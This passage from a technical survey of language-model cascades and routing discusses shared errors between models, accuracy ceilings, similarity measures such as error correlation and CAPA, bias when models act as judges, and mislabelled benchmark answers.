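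Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts on each of the seven panels with rating scales, 84 in all, and looked up the three language models' verdicts on the same pairs. Of these 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%.

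The expected rates are high because Rao and Callison-Burch used a demanding baseline. For each language model, they calculated how often it gave that same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human rating. The baseline therefore already allows for a model being harsher than the human raters. The excess was smaller over all of Jev's errors, at 19 to 34 points on six panels and 9 on the seventh. On every panel it was largest among the most confident errors, which a cascade keeps, and escalating those would mostly have produced the same wrong answer again.

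### How little the cascades gained

The next table shows the best cascade with Jev first on each panel. The large model is Luna on LFQA and Gemini on the other eight. Rao and Callison-Burch counted the verdicts that only one of the two models got right, and the ceilings here follow from those counts. They chose each threshold in hindsight, which makes the cascades look somewhat better than they are.

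| Texts graded | Jev | Large model | Cascade | Ceiling | Ceiling if independent | Kept, only Jev right | Kept, only large model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | 80.1% | 76.1% | 80.6% | 86.8% | 95.2% | 63 | 26 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 77.3% | 79.6% | 81.5% | 87.7% | 95.4% | 18 | 10 |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 13.4% | 29.8% | 29.8% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 0 | 0 |
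| Turns in a dialogue (FED-Turn) | 61.5% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% | 10 | 8 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 51.9% | 59.7% | 59.7% | 64.8% | 80.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 48.6% | 54.3% | 54.8% | 62.2% | 76.5% | 14 | 12 |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 68.7% | 71.5% | 72.1% | 76.3% | 91.1% | 2 | 0 |
| Factual chat (USR-TC) | 67.5% | 70.6% | 70.8% | 77.8% | 90.4% | 2 | 1 |
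| Personal chat (USR-PC) | 70.2% | 74.6% | 75.9% | 79.9% | 92.4% | 10 | 6 |

The cascade's whole advantage over its large model is the difference between the last two columns. On HealthBench, for example, only Jev was right on 18 kept verdicts and only Gemini on 10, a difference of 8 in 406, or 2.0 points. The gain over Gemini was larger on RiceChem, at 4.5 points, but Jev was already more accurate than Gemini there. With a differently worded question, Jev scored 81.0% on its own, more than the cascade.

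Shared errors lower the ceiling by 7 to 16 points compared with independent errors. But they are only part of the reason for the small gains, because on eight of the nine panels the ceiling is still about 5 to 11 points above the large model. On USR-TC, Jev alone was right on 26 verdicts, which could have added 7 points, but its confidence was high enough to keep only 2 of those verdicts. A better confidence score could therefore have improved accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch mostly emphasize shared mistakes, though they also report that Jev's confidence was high enough to keep few of the verdicts that could have helped.

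An operator would want a cascade to beat the best single model available, which is not always the cascade's large model. No Jev cascade that escalated to one of the three cheap language models beat the best single model by more than 2.7 points, including in repeat runs where the language models reasoned for longer or judged all of a text's criteria at once. When Rao and Callison-Burch used each developer's more expensive model instead, the largest gain over the best single model of either price level was 1.7 points. On held-out data, the Jev cascades in the main experiment scored 0.1 to 7.3 points below the best single model on six of the nine panels.

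Rao and Callison-Burch also looked for the cheapest cascade that matched the most accurate language model on each panel. With Jev first, the cascade cost less than half as much as that language model on seven panels, and on RiceChem it cost 6.6% as much. On held-out data, these cascades were at most 2.1 points less accurate than the language models they were meant to match. When the language models judged all the criteria for a text together, which is cheaper, the cascade cost less than half as much on only four panels.

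### The Decider and the essays

Cascades that started with the Decider gained no more than 1.7 points over the best single model, but for a different reason. On six of the nine panels, the best single model was already the Decider itself, in one of the ways Rao and Callison-Burch had of putting the question to it. Its cascade on the ELLIPSE essays scored 17.4 points more than the language model behind it, and its cascade on HelpSteer2 scored 8.9 points more. Its mistakes clearly differed from the language models' on these panels. That was little help to a cascade, because it mostly meant that the Decider was right and the language models were wrong, so there was little reason to escalate. (HelpSteer2's labels were also in the Decider's training data, which may have helped it there.)

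ELLIPSE is the main exception to the pattern of repeated answers. Two trained raters scored learners' essays from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and raters who agree about an essay's faults can still differ in how harshly they score it. Jev and the three language models were far too harsh. The human ratings put 36% of the verdicts at level 4 or 5, while none of these models put more than about 4% there. The Decider reached 51.0% accuracy, close to the 51.4% that individual human raters achieved. On the Decider's most confident errors, all 36 of the language models' verdicts were also wrong. Sixteen repeated the Decider's answer, slightly fewer than the baseline predicts, and the other 20 rated the essay even further below the human score than the Decider had. All 36 were therefore shared errors, even where the answers differed, and escalating them would not have helped.

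Rao and Callison-Burch give several reasons for caution about the labels. Six of the seven panels with rating scales have more than one human rater per verdict, and 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors on those six panels were on texts the raters disagreed about, so some of these errors may be reasonable verdicts. Rater disagreement cannot explain the results on HealthBench, where the physicians were unanimous on 11 of Jev's 12 confident errors and the three language models repeated its wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts. Nearly half of the ELLIPSE labels are averages that fall exactly between two levels, so they depend on how the averages are rounded. On LFQA, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer did about as well as the models. The human raters also used each benchmark's own instructions, while the models read rewritten criteria, so conventions missing from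 the rewritten text could make every model wrong in the same way.

The samples are also small. Each panel with rating scales contains 10% or 20% of its benchmark, and the study covers only two decision models. The 2.0-point gain on HealthBench comes from the difference between 18 verdicts and 10, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

### When every model is wrong

The ceiling applies to larger groups of models too. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured it for up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen writes β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Any system that returns one of the models' answers, whether it is a cascade, a router or a vote, can score at most 1 − β. The most it can gain over the best single model is

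share the best model gets wrong − β

In the running example this is 15% − 11% = 4 points, the same as the share of harms.

| Task | Models | Questions | Best single model | Ceiling | Questions all models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 |

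The perfect ceiling in science is largely due to the multiple-choice format. With four options per question, the chance that 52 models guessing independently at random would all miss a given question is about one in three million. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, all 18 models tested missed the same 10 of 79 questions, or 12.7%, as marked by a panel of five language models. The figure fell to 3.8% when one favourable judge was enough to count an answer as right, and rose to 24.1% when all five had to agree.

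Because β is estimated from so few questions, Chen adds a bound that allows for sampling error. An operator grades the models on n questions and counts the number, K, that every model gets wrong. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method, then gives the lowest value of β that is reasonably compatible with that count. Subtracting this value from 1 gives an upper limit on the ceiling. In the running example, 110 shared errors in 1,000 questions put β at about 9.4% or more, with 95% confidence. If the large model's accuracy is exactly 85%, no cascade built from these two models can beat it by more than about 5.6 points. With 11 shared errors in 100 questions, the limit on the improvement would be about 8.7 points. If this limit is smaller than the improvement an operator needs, the cascade is not worth building for accuracy. A high limit does not show that any usable rule can find the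 right answers.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Researchers often summarise overlap by the average correlation between pairs of models. For a two-model cascade, this correlation and the two accuracies are enough to calculate the shared errors. With three or more models they are not. Chen gives an example with three models, each wrong on half the questions, in which any two are both wrong on a quarter of them. This could happen in two ways:

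- Exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the questions, and none is wrong on the rest. At least one model is always right, so the ceiling is 100%.
- Exactly one model is wrong on three quarters of the questions, and all three are wrong on the rest. The ceiling is 75%.

Every pair has the same correlation in both cases, namely zero.

Estimates based on pairs tend to be too optimistic for large groups. If every model fails on the same 5% of questions and each errs independently 20% of the time on the rest, two models are both wrong on 8.8% of the questions. Adding models lowers the share that all of them miss, but never below 5%. The usual statistical model, a Gaussian copula, instead predicts a share that keeps falling towards zero as the group grows. Fitted to the pairwise correlations on MATH-500, it predicted that all 67 models would miss 2.1% of the questions. They missed 5.2%,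 about 2.5 times as many (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). Chen found no such discrepancy for two models, but it grew steadily with group size. An earlier version of the analysis used an unsuitable type of correlation and put the ratio at 32, so the size of the effect is sensitive to the method.

### The gap between the ceiling and a working system

Chen also tested how much of the possible gain a router could capture. On a mixture of four fairly easy benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. A router trained to choose a model from the wording of the question captured about 9% of the difference, but the interval included zero. Two routers with more elaborate designs did worse than using the best model every time. A fourth router used GPT-5 mini to choose, and it chose that same best model for every question. Chen did not train routers for the 67-model group, so these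 results apply only to the 15-model group.

Much larger experiments had similar results. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and even the best configurations fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of the ceiling. Most of the shortfall came from questions that only a few of the models could answer. Routers had learned which models were good in general, which is little help when the strongest models are wrong and a weaker one is right. *OrchSLM* (2026) found that adding models to a group of small ones kept raising the ceiling, but the routed system's accuracy usually peaked at three or four models. The extra models added new right answers, but also consistent wrong ones that made the right answers harder to identify.

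Unlike these routers, a cascade can use the small model's answer. Chen built one from GPT-5 nano and Claude Opus 4.8, using the agreement among five answers from the small model as the escalation score. On held-out questions, it scored 11.4 points more than random escalation at the same cost. This gain does not show that the cascade came close to its ceiling.

### How much of the ceiling is luck?

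Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose each of two models has an independent 50% chance of getting a question right. If an evaluation records one answer from each, at least one will be right 75% of the time. But a router that picks a model in advance will be right only 50% of the time on average. A cascade could reach 75%, but only if its score measured whether the first model's answer was right on that run, and not just how hard the question was.

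In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) separated luck from ability by collecting 30 answers from each model to each of the 500 MATH-500 problems. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 76.2%, and Nemotron Super 49B, a reasoning model derived from it, averaged 96.1%. Choosing the better model for each problem would have given 96.7%, only about 0.6 points more than always using Nemotron Super, which was already so accurate that it left very little for another model to correct. With only one answer recorded from each model, that figure could have appeared to be anywhere from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which answers were recorded. Adding Nemotron Nano 9B, which was as accurate as Nemotron Super, raised the possible gain over the best single model to 1.27 points.

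Luck matters less on harder material. Lu and colleagues repeated their measurement on one benchmark with ten answers per model and counted a model as right only if most of its answers were. The ceiling fell from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of the gap between the ceiling and the best router remained. *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which also corrects for this kind of bias, estimates that a perfect router would make on average 54% fewer errors than the best single model across its tests. In the running example, a perfect choice between the two answers would remove 40 of the large model's 150 errors, or 27%.

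Marking errors can move the ceiling in either direction. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, gave 51,689 questions to four Gemma 4 models and had a language model mark the answers. It marked all four models wrong on 17.0% of the questions. But a strict length limit had cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU, and the marker often rejected answers that chose the correct option. It gave the largest model full marks on 58.3% of the MMLU questions, while that model scored 82.1% by the answer key. On medical exam questions the marker was too lenient, giving 88.8% compared with 83.3% by the answer key. An operator who marked a cascade this way could count a truncated answer as a shared error, or a fluent wrong answer as a rescue.

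## How alike are the mistakes of different language models?

When two models both miss the question about the planet closest to Earth, a cascade does equally badly whether both answer Venus or one answers Venus and the other Mars. The difference matters in a vote with a third model that correctly answers Mercury, because two votes for Venus would win, while one vote for each planet would be a tie. It also matters when one model checks another's work, because a model tends to approve wrong answers that it would have given too.

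A cascade depends on how often both models are wrong, while voting and checking also depend on how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Many studies of similarity report only the second quantity, or combine the two in one number. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a combined measure but shows how to separate it into two factors. Of the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong, it measures the share on which both give the same wrong answer. This equals the share of those questions that both get wrong, multiplied by the fraction of these joint errors on which the answers match.

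Suppose that every question in the running example has four options, and that the models choose the same wrong option on 66 of their 110 shared errors, or 60%. At least one model is wrong on 340 questions. Both are wrong on 32% of these, and they choose the same wrong option on 19%. Only the 32% affects the cascade, because escalating a question that both models get wrong doesn't correct it, whether or not their answers match.

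### Comparing only right and wrong

The error correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two models' mistakes, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0. If b is the share of questions on which both models are wrong, then

error correlation = (b − e_s × e_l) / √(e_s × (1 − e_s) × e_l × (1 − e_l))

In the running example, this is (0.11 − 0.045) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 0.40. It would be zero if the mistakes were independent.

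Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turn the formula round to get the shared errors from the correlation:

b = e_s × e_l + error correlation × √(e_s × (1 − e_s) × e_l × (1 − e_l))

The square root is 0.164 in the running example, so lowering the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30 would remove about 16 shared errors per 1,000 questions. A small rise in either model's error rate could cancel this modest improvement. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested how often pairs of open-weight models both accepted a false statement. They used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but shared errors hardly differed, at 9.8% and 8.9% of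 false statements. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but shared errors were slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

Correlations are also hard to compare between pairs of models with different accuracies. Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, so in the running example b can't exceed 15% and the correlation can't exceed 0.64. If the large model were wrong on only 5% of questions and the small model missed all of those too, the correlation would be 0.35. An operator might take that for less overlap than a correlation of 0.40, even though the overlap would be as large as possible.

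Error consistency is a similar measure, which researchers first used to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. It starts with the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, here 66% + 11% = 77%. Independent models with the same accuracies would reach 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 64%. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

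(0.77 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.36

The correction for chance is essential because the raw agreement rate makes any two good models look alike. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent.

### Comparing the answers themselves

Error consistency treats Venus and Mars as the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that distinguishes them. It also uses the probabilities the models give to each option. The overall formula is the same as for error consistency:

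CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA calculates this chance by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products, then averages it over all questions. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top choices differ, so a measure based on top choices would count this as complete disagreement, but CAPA's observed agreement is about 50%.

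The expected agreement has two parts:

a_s × a_l + (1 − a_s) × (1 − a_l) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

Here a_s and a_l are the average probabilities that the small and large models give to the right option. The second part assumes that a model spreads the rest of its probability evenly over the wrong options.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, one can assign a probability of 1 to the option it chose. In the running example, the models choose the same option on 660 + 66 = 726 questions, or 72.6%. The expected agreement is 59.5% + 4.5%/3 = 61%, so CAPA is 11.6/39, or about 0.30.

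A pair of models with a higher CAPA can still work better in a cascade. Another pair might have accuracies of 70% and 85% but only 90 shared errors, with both models choosing the same wrong option every time. Its CAPA would be 0.31, so its models would look slightly more alike than the first pair's. But it would have 210 rescues instead of 190, and a ceiling of 91% instead of 89%.

| Measure | Running example | Use for a cascade |
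|---|---|---|
| Share of questions both models get wrong | 11% | Gives the ceiling directly |
| Error correlation | 0.40 | Gives the shared errors if both error rates are known |
| Error consistency | 0.36 | Gives the shared errors if both error rates are known |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | None, because it ignores how many errors the models share |
| CAPA | 0.30 | Can rank pairs wrongly, because it mixes shared errors with matching answers |

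Even the first three measures do not show how many of the shared errors a particular escalation score will send to the large model, because they describe the whole set of questions.

### Evidence from two large leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models' wrong answers match, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same option. They then used a regression to estimate how this rate varied with the models' characteristics. The last three rows of the table show the estimated increases.

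| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if models chose wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | not known for many models |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

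The random rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would at random.

Models that share a developer or an architecture clearly tend to give more similar wrong answers, but on Helm the models' accuracy made much more difference than their developer. Some of the closest matches had no obvious explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

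A cascade usually pairs a weaker model with a stronger one. If one model is a standard deviation below average and the other is a standard deviation above, the regression predicts agreement about 2 points lower than for two average models. That is still far above the random rate. But none of these figures show how many questions both models missed, so an operator can't use them to calculate a ceiling.

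### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with ability. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that models derived from one another would not distort the result. Average CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups on a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), and the trend held within individual subjects. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

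Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. With only two choices, two models that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer, so the error correlation covers both quantities. On 400 comparisons from the RewardBench dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56. The average was 0.20 among five small open-weight models (models anyone can download) and 0.07 for pairs of one frontier model and one small model. The frontier models in those mixed pairs included three Gemini models.

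Combining these averages with the models' accuracies gives a rough idea of the shared errors.

| Pair | Accuracy | Error correlation | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small open-weight models | 66% each | 0.20 | about 16% | 12% |
| Two of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% each | 0.56 | about 5% | 0.6% |
| One small model and one frontier model | 66% and 89% | 0.07 | about 5% | 4% |

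The frontier models' mistakes are much more alike than the small models' mistakes, but the frontier models share fewer mistakes because they make fewer. Greater similarity therefore does not mean that a cascade has more shared errors. By these estimates, a frontier model would correct about 86% of a small model's mistakes, but only about 40% of another frontier model's.

The low correlation for mixed pairs may be partly due to guessing. A model that could answer a third of these questions and guessed the rest with even odds would score 67%, about what the small models scored, and its wrong guesses would be unrelated to the frontier model's mistakes. Some small and large models differ less. The two Qwen models that Wang and colleagues tested are closer in ability, and their mistake counts imply an error correlation of about 0.62.

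Other recent measurements mostly fall between these extremes. Josef Chen tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average error correlation of 0.46 on a mixture of fairly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on MMLU-Pro. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families (0.53 versus 0.46 on the mixture, and 0.40 versus 0.38 on MMLU-Pro). The running example's 0.40 is therefore realistic, but correlations between similar models do not reliably predict the correlation in a cascade whose models differ greatly in accuracy.

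### What counts as chance, and what counts as a mistake?

A baseline of one in three assumes that a question's three wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true because test writers try to include plausible wrong answers. Models may also prefer certain positions in the list. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions but keeps the number of times it chose each letter. The comparison covered only 46 science questions, and a comparison with 12 shared errors did not reach statistical significance.

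Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, shows that a preference for certain answer letters can distort such results. Apart from differences in overall skill, this preference was the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the content of the answer. It came mostly from one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B.

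Tieman and Markou adjust for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. A pair scores above zero only if its wrong answers match more often than that. The method helps find unusually similar pairs, but it subtracts the mistakes that nearly all models share, so a pair that scores near zero may still share many errors. Those common mistakes still limit how much escalation helps in a cascade.

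Models sometimes appear to share a mistake because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro and found 160 questions that all of them missed. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of those seven, the official answer was incorrect or more than one option was right. Such questions inflate the count of shared errors, and they make up a larger share of the "errors" as models improve. An operator who finds a cluster of identical mistakes should check the answer key before replacing a model.

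### Law, forecasts and written answers

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure seems to cover all the models that missed a question, so it is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' figure for pairs.

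The effect on voting was large. The models averaged about 75%, and 15 models with that accuracy and independent mistakes would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. The actual majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so picking the right answer whenever a model gave it could in principle have brought a large gain, but majority voting did not achieve this. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair, because they referred to a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling made after the models' training.

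Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often their answers agreed. They report that the groups followed ability more than developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about whether strong models share mistakes, because agreement includes questions that both models got right. Opus and Gemini were so accurate that they must have shared the right answer on at least 77% of the questions. For the two weakest models, that minimum was 16%.

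*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar problem with voting. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of effective votes divides the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1) × the average correlation, which here gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. On one set of 1,000 questions, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On another, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. The number of effective votes measures how much evidence a panel provides, but it is of little use for assessing a two-model cascade, which doesn't use voting.

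Forecasting gives the highest correlation. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77. Some questions may have appeared in the models' training data along with their outcomes, but the correlation was still 0.78 after the most suspicious ones were removed. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

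These errors differ from wrong answers on a test because Spiro calculated them by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast, so all the models' errors depend on the same outcome. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have a correlation of exactly 1 by this measure, even though neither had any real opinion. The 0.77 therefore can't go into the formula for shared errors. However, all three models did share a real bias, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

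When models write answers instead of choosing from options, they may both be wrong more often but give the same wrong answer less often. Suppose two models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently. They will both be wrong 56% of the time, and will choose the same wrong option in a third of those cases. If they have to write an answer instead, they will both be wrong almost every time, but they may invent different answers. Chen's results on science questions fit the prediction that both models will be wrong more often, since average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% when Chen removed the options. A multiple-choice benchmark may therefore overstate a cascade's ceiling if the cascade's users want written answers.

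Different models sometimes invent the same answer, even when they could invent almost anything. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examines code in the programming language Rust that refers to things that do not exist. Of the invented module names (a module is a named unit of code), 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other inventions. These figures measure how often the inventions match, not how often two models fail on the same programming task.

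Goel and colleagues also give a version of CAPA for written answers. It counts exact matches and assumes that two independent models would never give the same wrong answer. This works for short answers such as numbers and names. Longer answers rarely match word for word even when they mean the same thing, so a person or another model usually has to judge whether their meanings match.

### When a model marks the answers

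Using a model as the judge can hide errors that an operator wants to count. Kim and colleagues tested this by using a strong model's own answers as the answer key for other models. If the judge and another model gave the same wrong answer, it counted as correct. In this test, every judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, and the overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own company. More accurate models were at a disadvantage, because their right answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had missed.

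Goel and colleagues used a more realistic set-up, in which nine judges read 39 models' written answers and decided whether each was right, without seeing the official answer. Each model also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave its true accuracy and its similarity to each judge, measured by CAPA. The correlation between a judge's scores for the models and its similarity to them averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since models similar to a good judge also tend to be good, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

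The table below shows how this can change an operator's counts in the running example. The counts in the second column are based on the true answers. In the third column, the operator treats the large model's answers as correct. In the fourth, a separate model judges the answers, and its only mistakes are accepting half of the 66 wrong answers that the other two models share.

| | True answers | Large model's answers as key | Separate judge |
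|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 660 | 726 | 693 |
| Rescue | 190 | 274 | 190 |
| Harm | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Shared error | 110 | 0 | 77 |
| Large model's accuracy | 85% | 100% | 88.3% |
| Ceiling | 89% | 100% | 92.3% |

When the large model is the judge, the results show no shared errors. Shared errors with matching answers count as right, and the other 44 count as rescues, along with all 40 harms. If answers match at the same rate among the kept questions, the cascade that escalates 400 questions appears to be 91% accurate, but its true accuracy is 81%.

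The separate judge distorts the results less, and the distortion is harder to notice. Rescues and harms stay the same, so the measured gain from escalation is still correct. But both models look more accurate than they are, and the measured error correlation falls from 0.40 to 0.32, so the operator would conclude that the two models' mistakes overlap less than they do. A judge that resembles the large model would also distort the gain, because it would accept some of that model's wrong answers where the small model gave a different answer.

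Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers. For a cascade, people should grade a random sample of the questions where the two models agree, since disagreements already attract attention. In the running example, the models agree on 726 questions and are wrong on 66 of them, so a sample of 200 would contain about 18 shared errors.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require marking the answers. In separate prompts, they show each model two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of their shared errors. It cannot catch the rest, where both models accept the false statement and reject the true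 one, because those answers are consistent.

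## Why do two models miss the same questions?

The two models in the running example share 65 more errors than they would if their mistakes were independent. Some questions may be too hard for both models, and some may have the wrong answer in the key. The models may also have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, they may share a parent model, or one may have learned from the other. An operator who wants less overlap needs to know which of these causes apply, because replacing a model helps with only some of them.

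### Questions that are hard for any model

Two unrelated models can miss the same question because it takes more reasoning steps than either can manage, or rare knowledge that neither has. Difficulty alone could explain much of the overlap in the running example, as the earlier calculations with easy and hard questions showed.

The evidence from real models, including the analysis in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, is only correlational, because "difficult" in these studies means only that many models miss the question. Models would also miss it if they had all been trained on the same false statement, or if the answer key were wrong.

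One way to separate these causes is to give a model longer to reason. That should help if a question is hard because it takes many steps. It is less likely to correct a false belief, and it can't correct a wrong answer key.

Unrelated models may also learn the same shortcuts. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' word predictions with simple statistics, such as how often short sequences of words occur. It found that models with different designs, sizes and training data went through similar phases during training. That might help explain why several models would give the familiar riddle's answer to the question about feathers and lead, although the study measured word predictions, not wrong answers.

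### Wrong or ambiguous reference answers

Two models can miss the same question because its answer key is wrong. One question in a widely used set of arithmetic problems asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer is 240, but the answer key gives 150 and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240, so two models that do the sum correctly will both be marked wrong.

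In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found this question by looking for an unusual pattern in the results of 114 models. More capable models are more likely to match the key on a normal question, but often less likely to match it when the key is wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve on which a sufficiently capable model always matches the key and another on which it never does. They flagged the question if the second fitted better.

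This method flagged 874 of about 19,000 questions from seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4, as the judge, classified 81% of them as mislabelled or lacking a single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. The share flagged ranged from under 1% in several mathematics sets to 32% in one set of chat responses.

Land and Bikel also examined by hand the 27 questions that every text-generating model had missed. They judged that 22 were mislabelled, five were a matter of taste, and none was simply too hard. Most of these questions asked which of two responses was better, and the answer key often listed a one-sentence summary as better than the full recipe or program that the user had requested. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary factual tests.

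Other audits have found similar problems:

- *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) describes 303 records from a simulated household in which the key named one container and the text named another at the same location. Four strong systems gave the container in the text 98–99% of the time, and the benchmark counted those answers as wrong.
- *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) flagged problems in 40 of the 55 types of question in a test of medical calculations. Physicians agreed with all seven of the flagged errors they reviewed in the first phase.
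- *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examined human preferences between pairs of responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 labelling errors, and other models disagreed with the faulty labels 73–83% of the time. Preferences are partly subjective, though, and the three companies' models used as judges all agreed on only 48% of pairs.

Wrong answer keys can also distort comparisons between systems. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of database questions in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

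Suppose the operator in the running example finds that the answer key is wrong on 30 questions. On 20 of these, both models had given the right answer. On eight, only the large model was right, and the small model's wrong answer matched the key, so the operator had counted a rescue as a harm. On the other two, only the small model was right, and the large model's wrong answer matched the key, so the operator had counted a harm as a rescue.

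| | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 660 | 680 |
| Rescue | 190 | 196 |
| Harm | 40 | 34 |
| Shared error | 110 | 90 |
| Small model's accuracy | 70% | 71.4% |
| Large model's accuracy | 85% | 87.6% |
| Ceiling | 89% | 91% |
| Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.37 |

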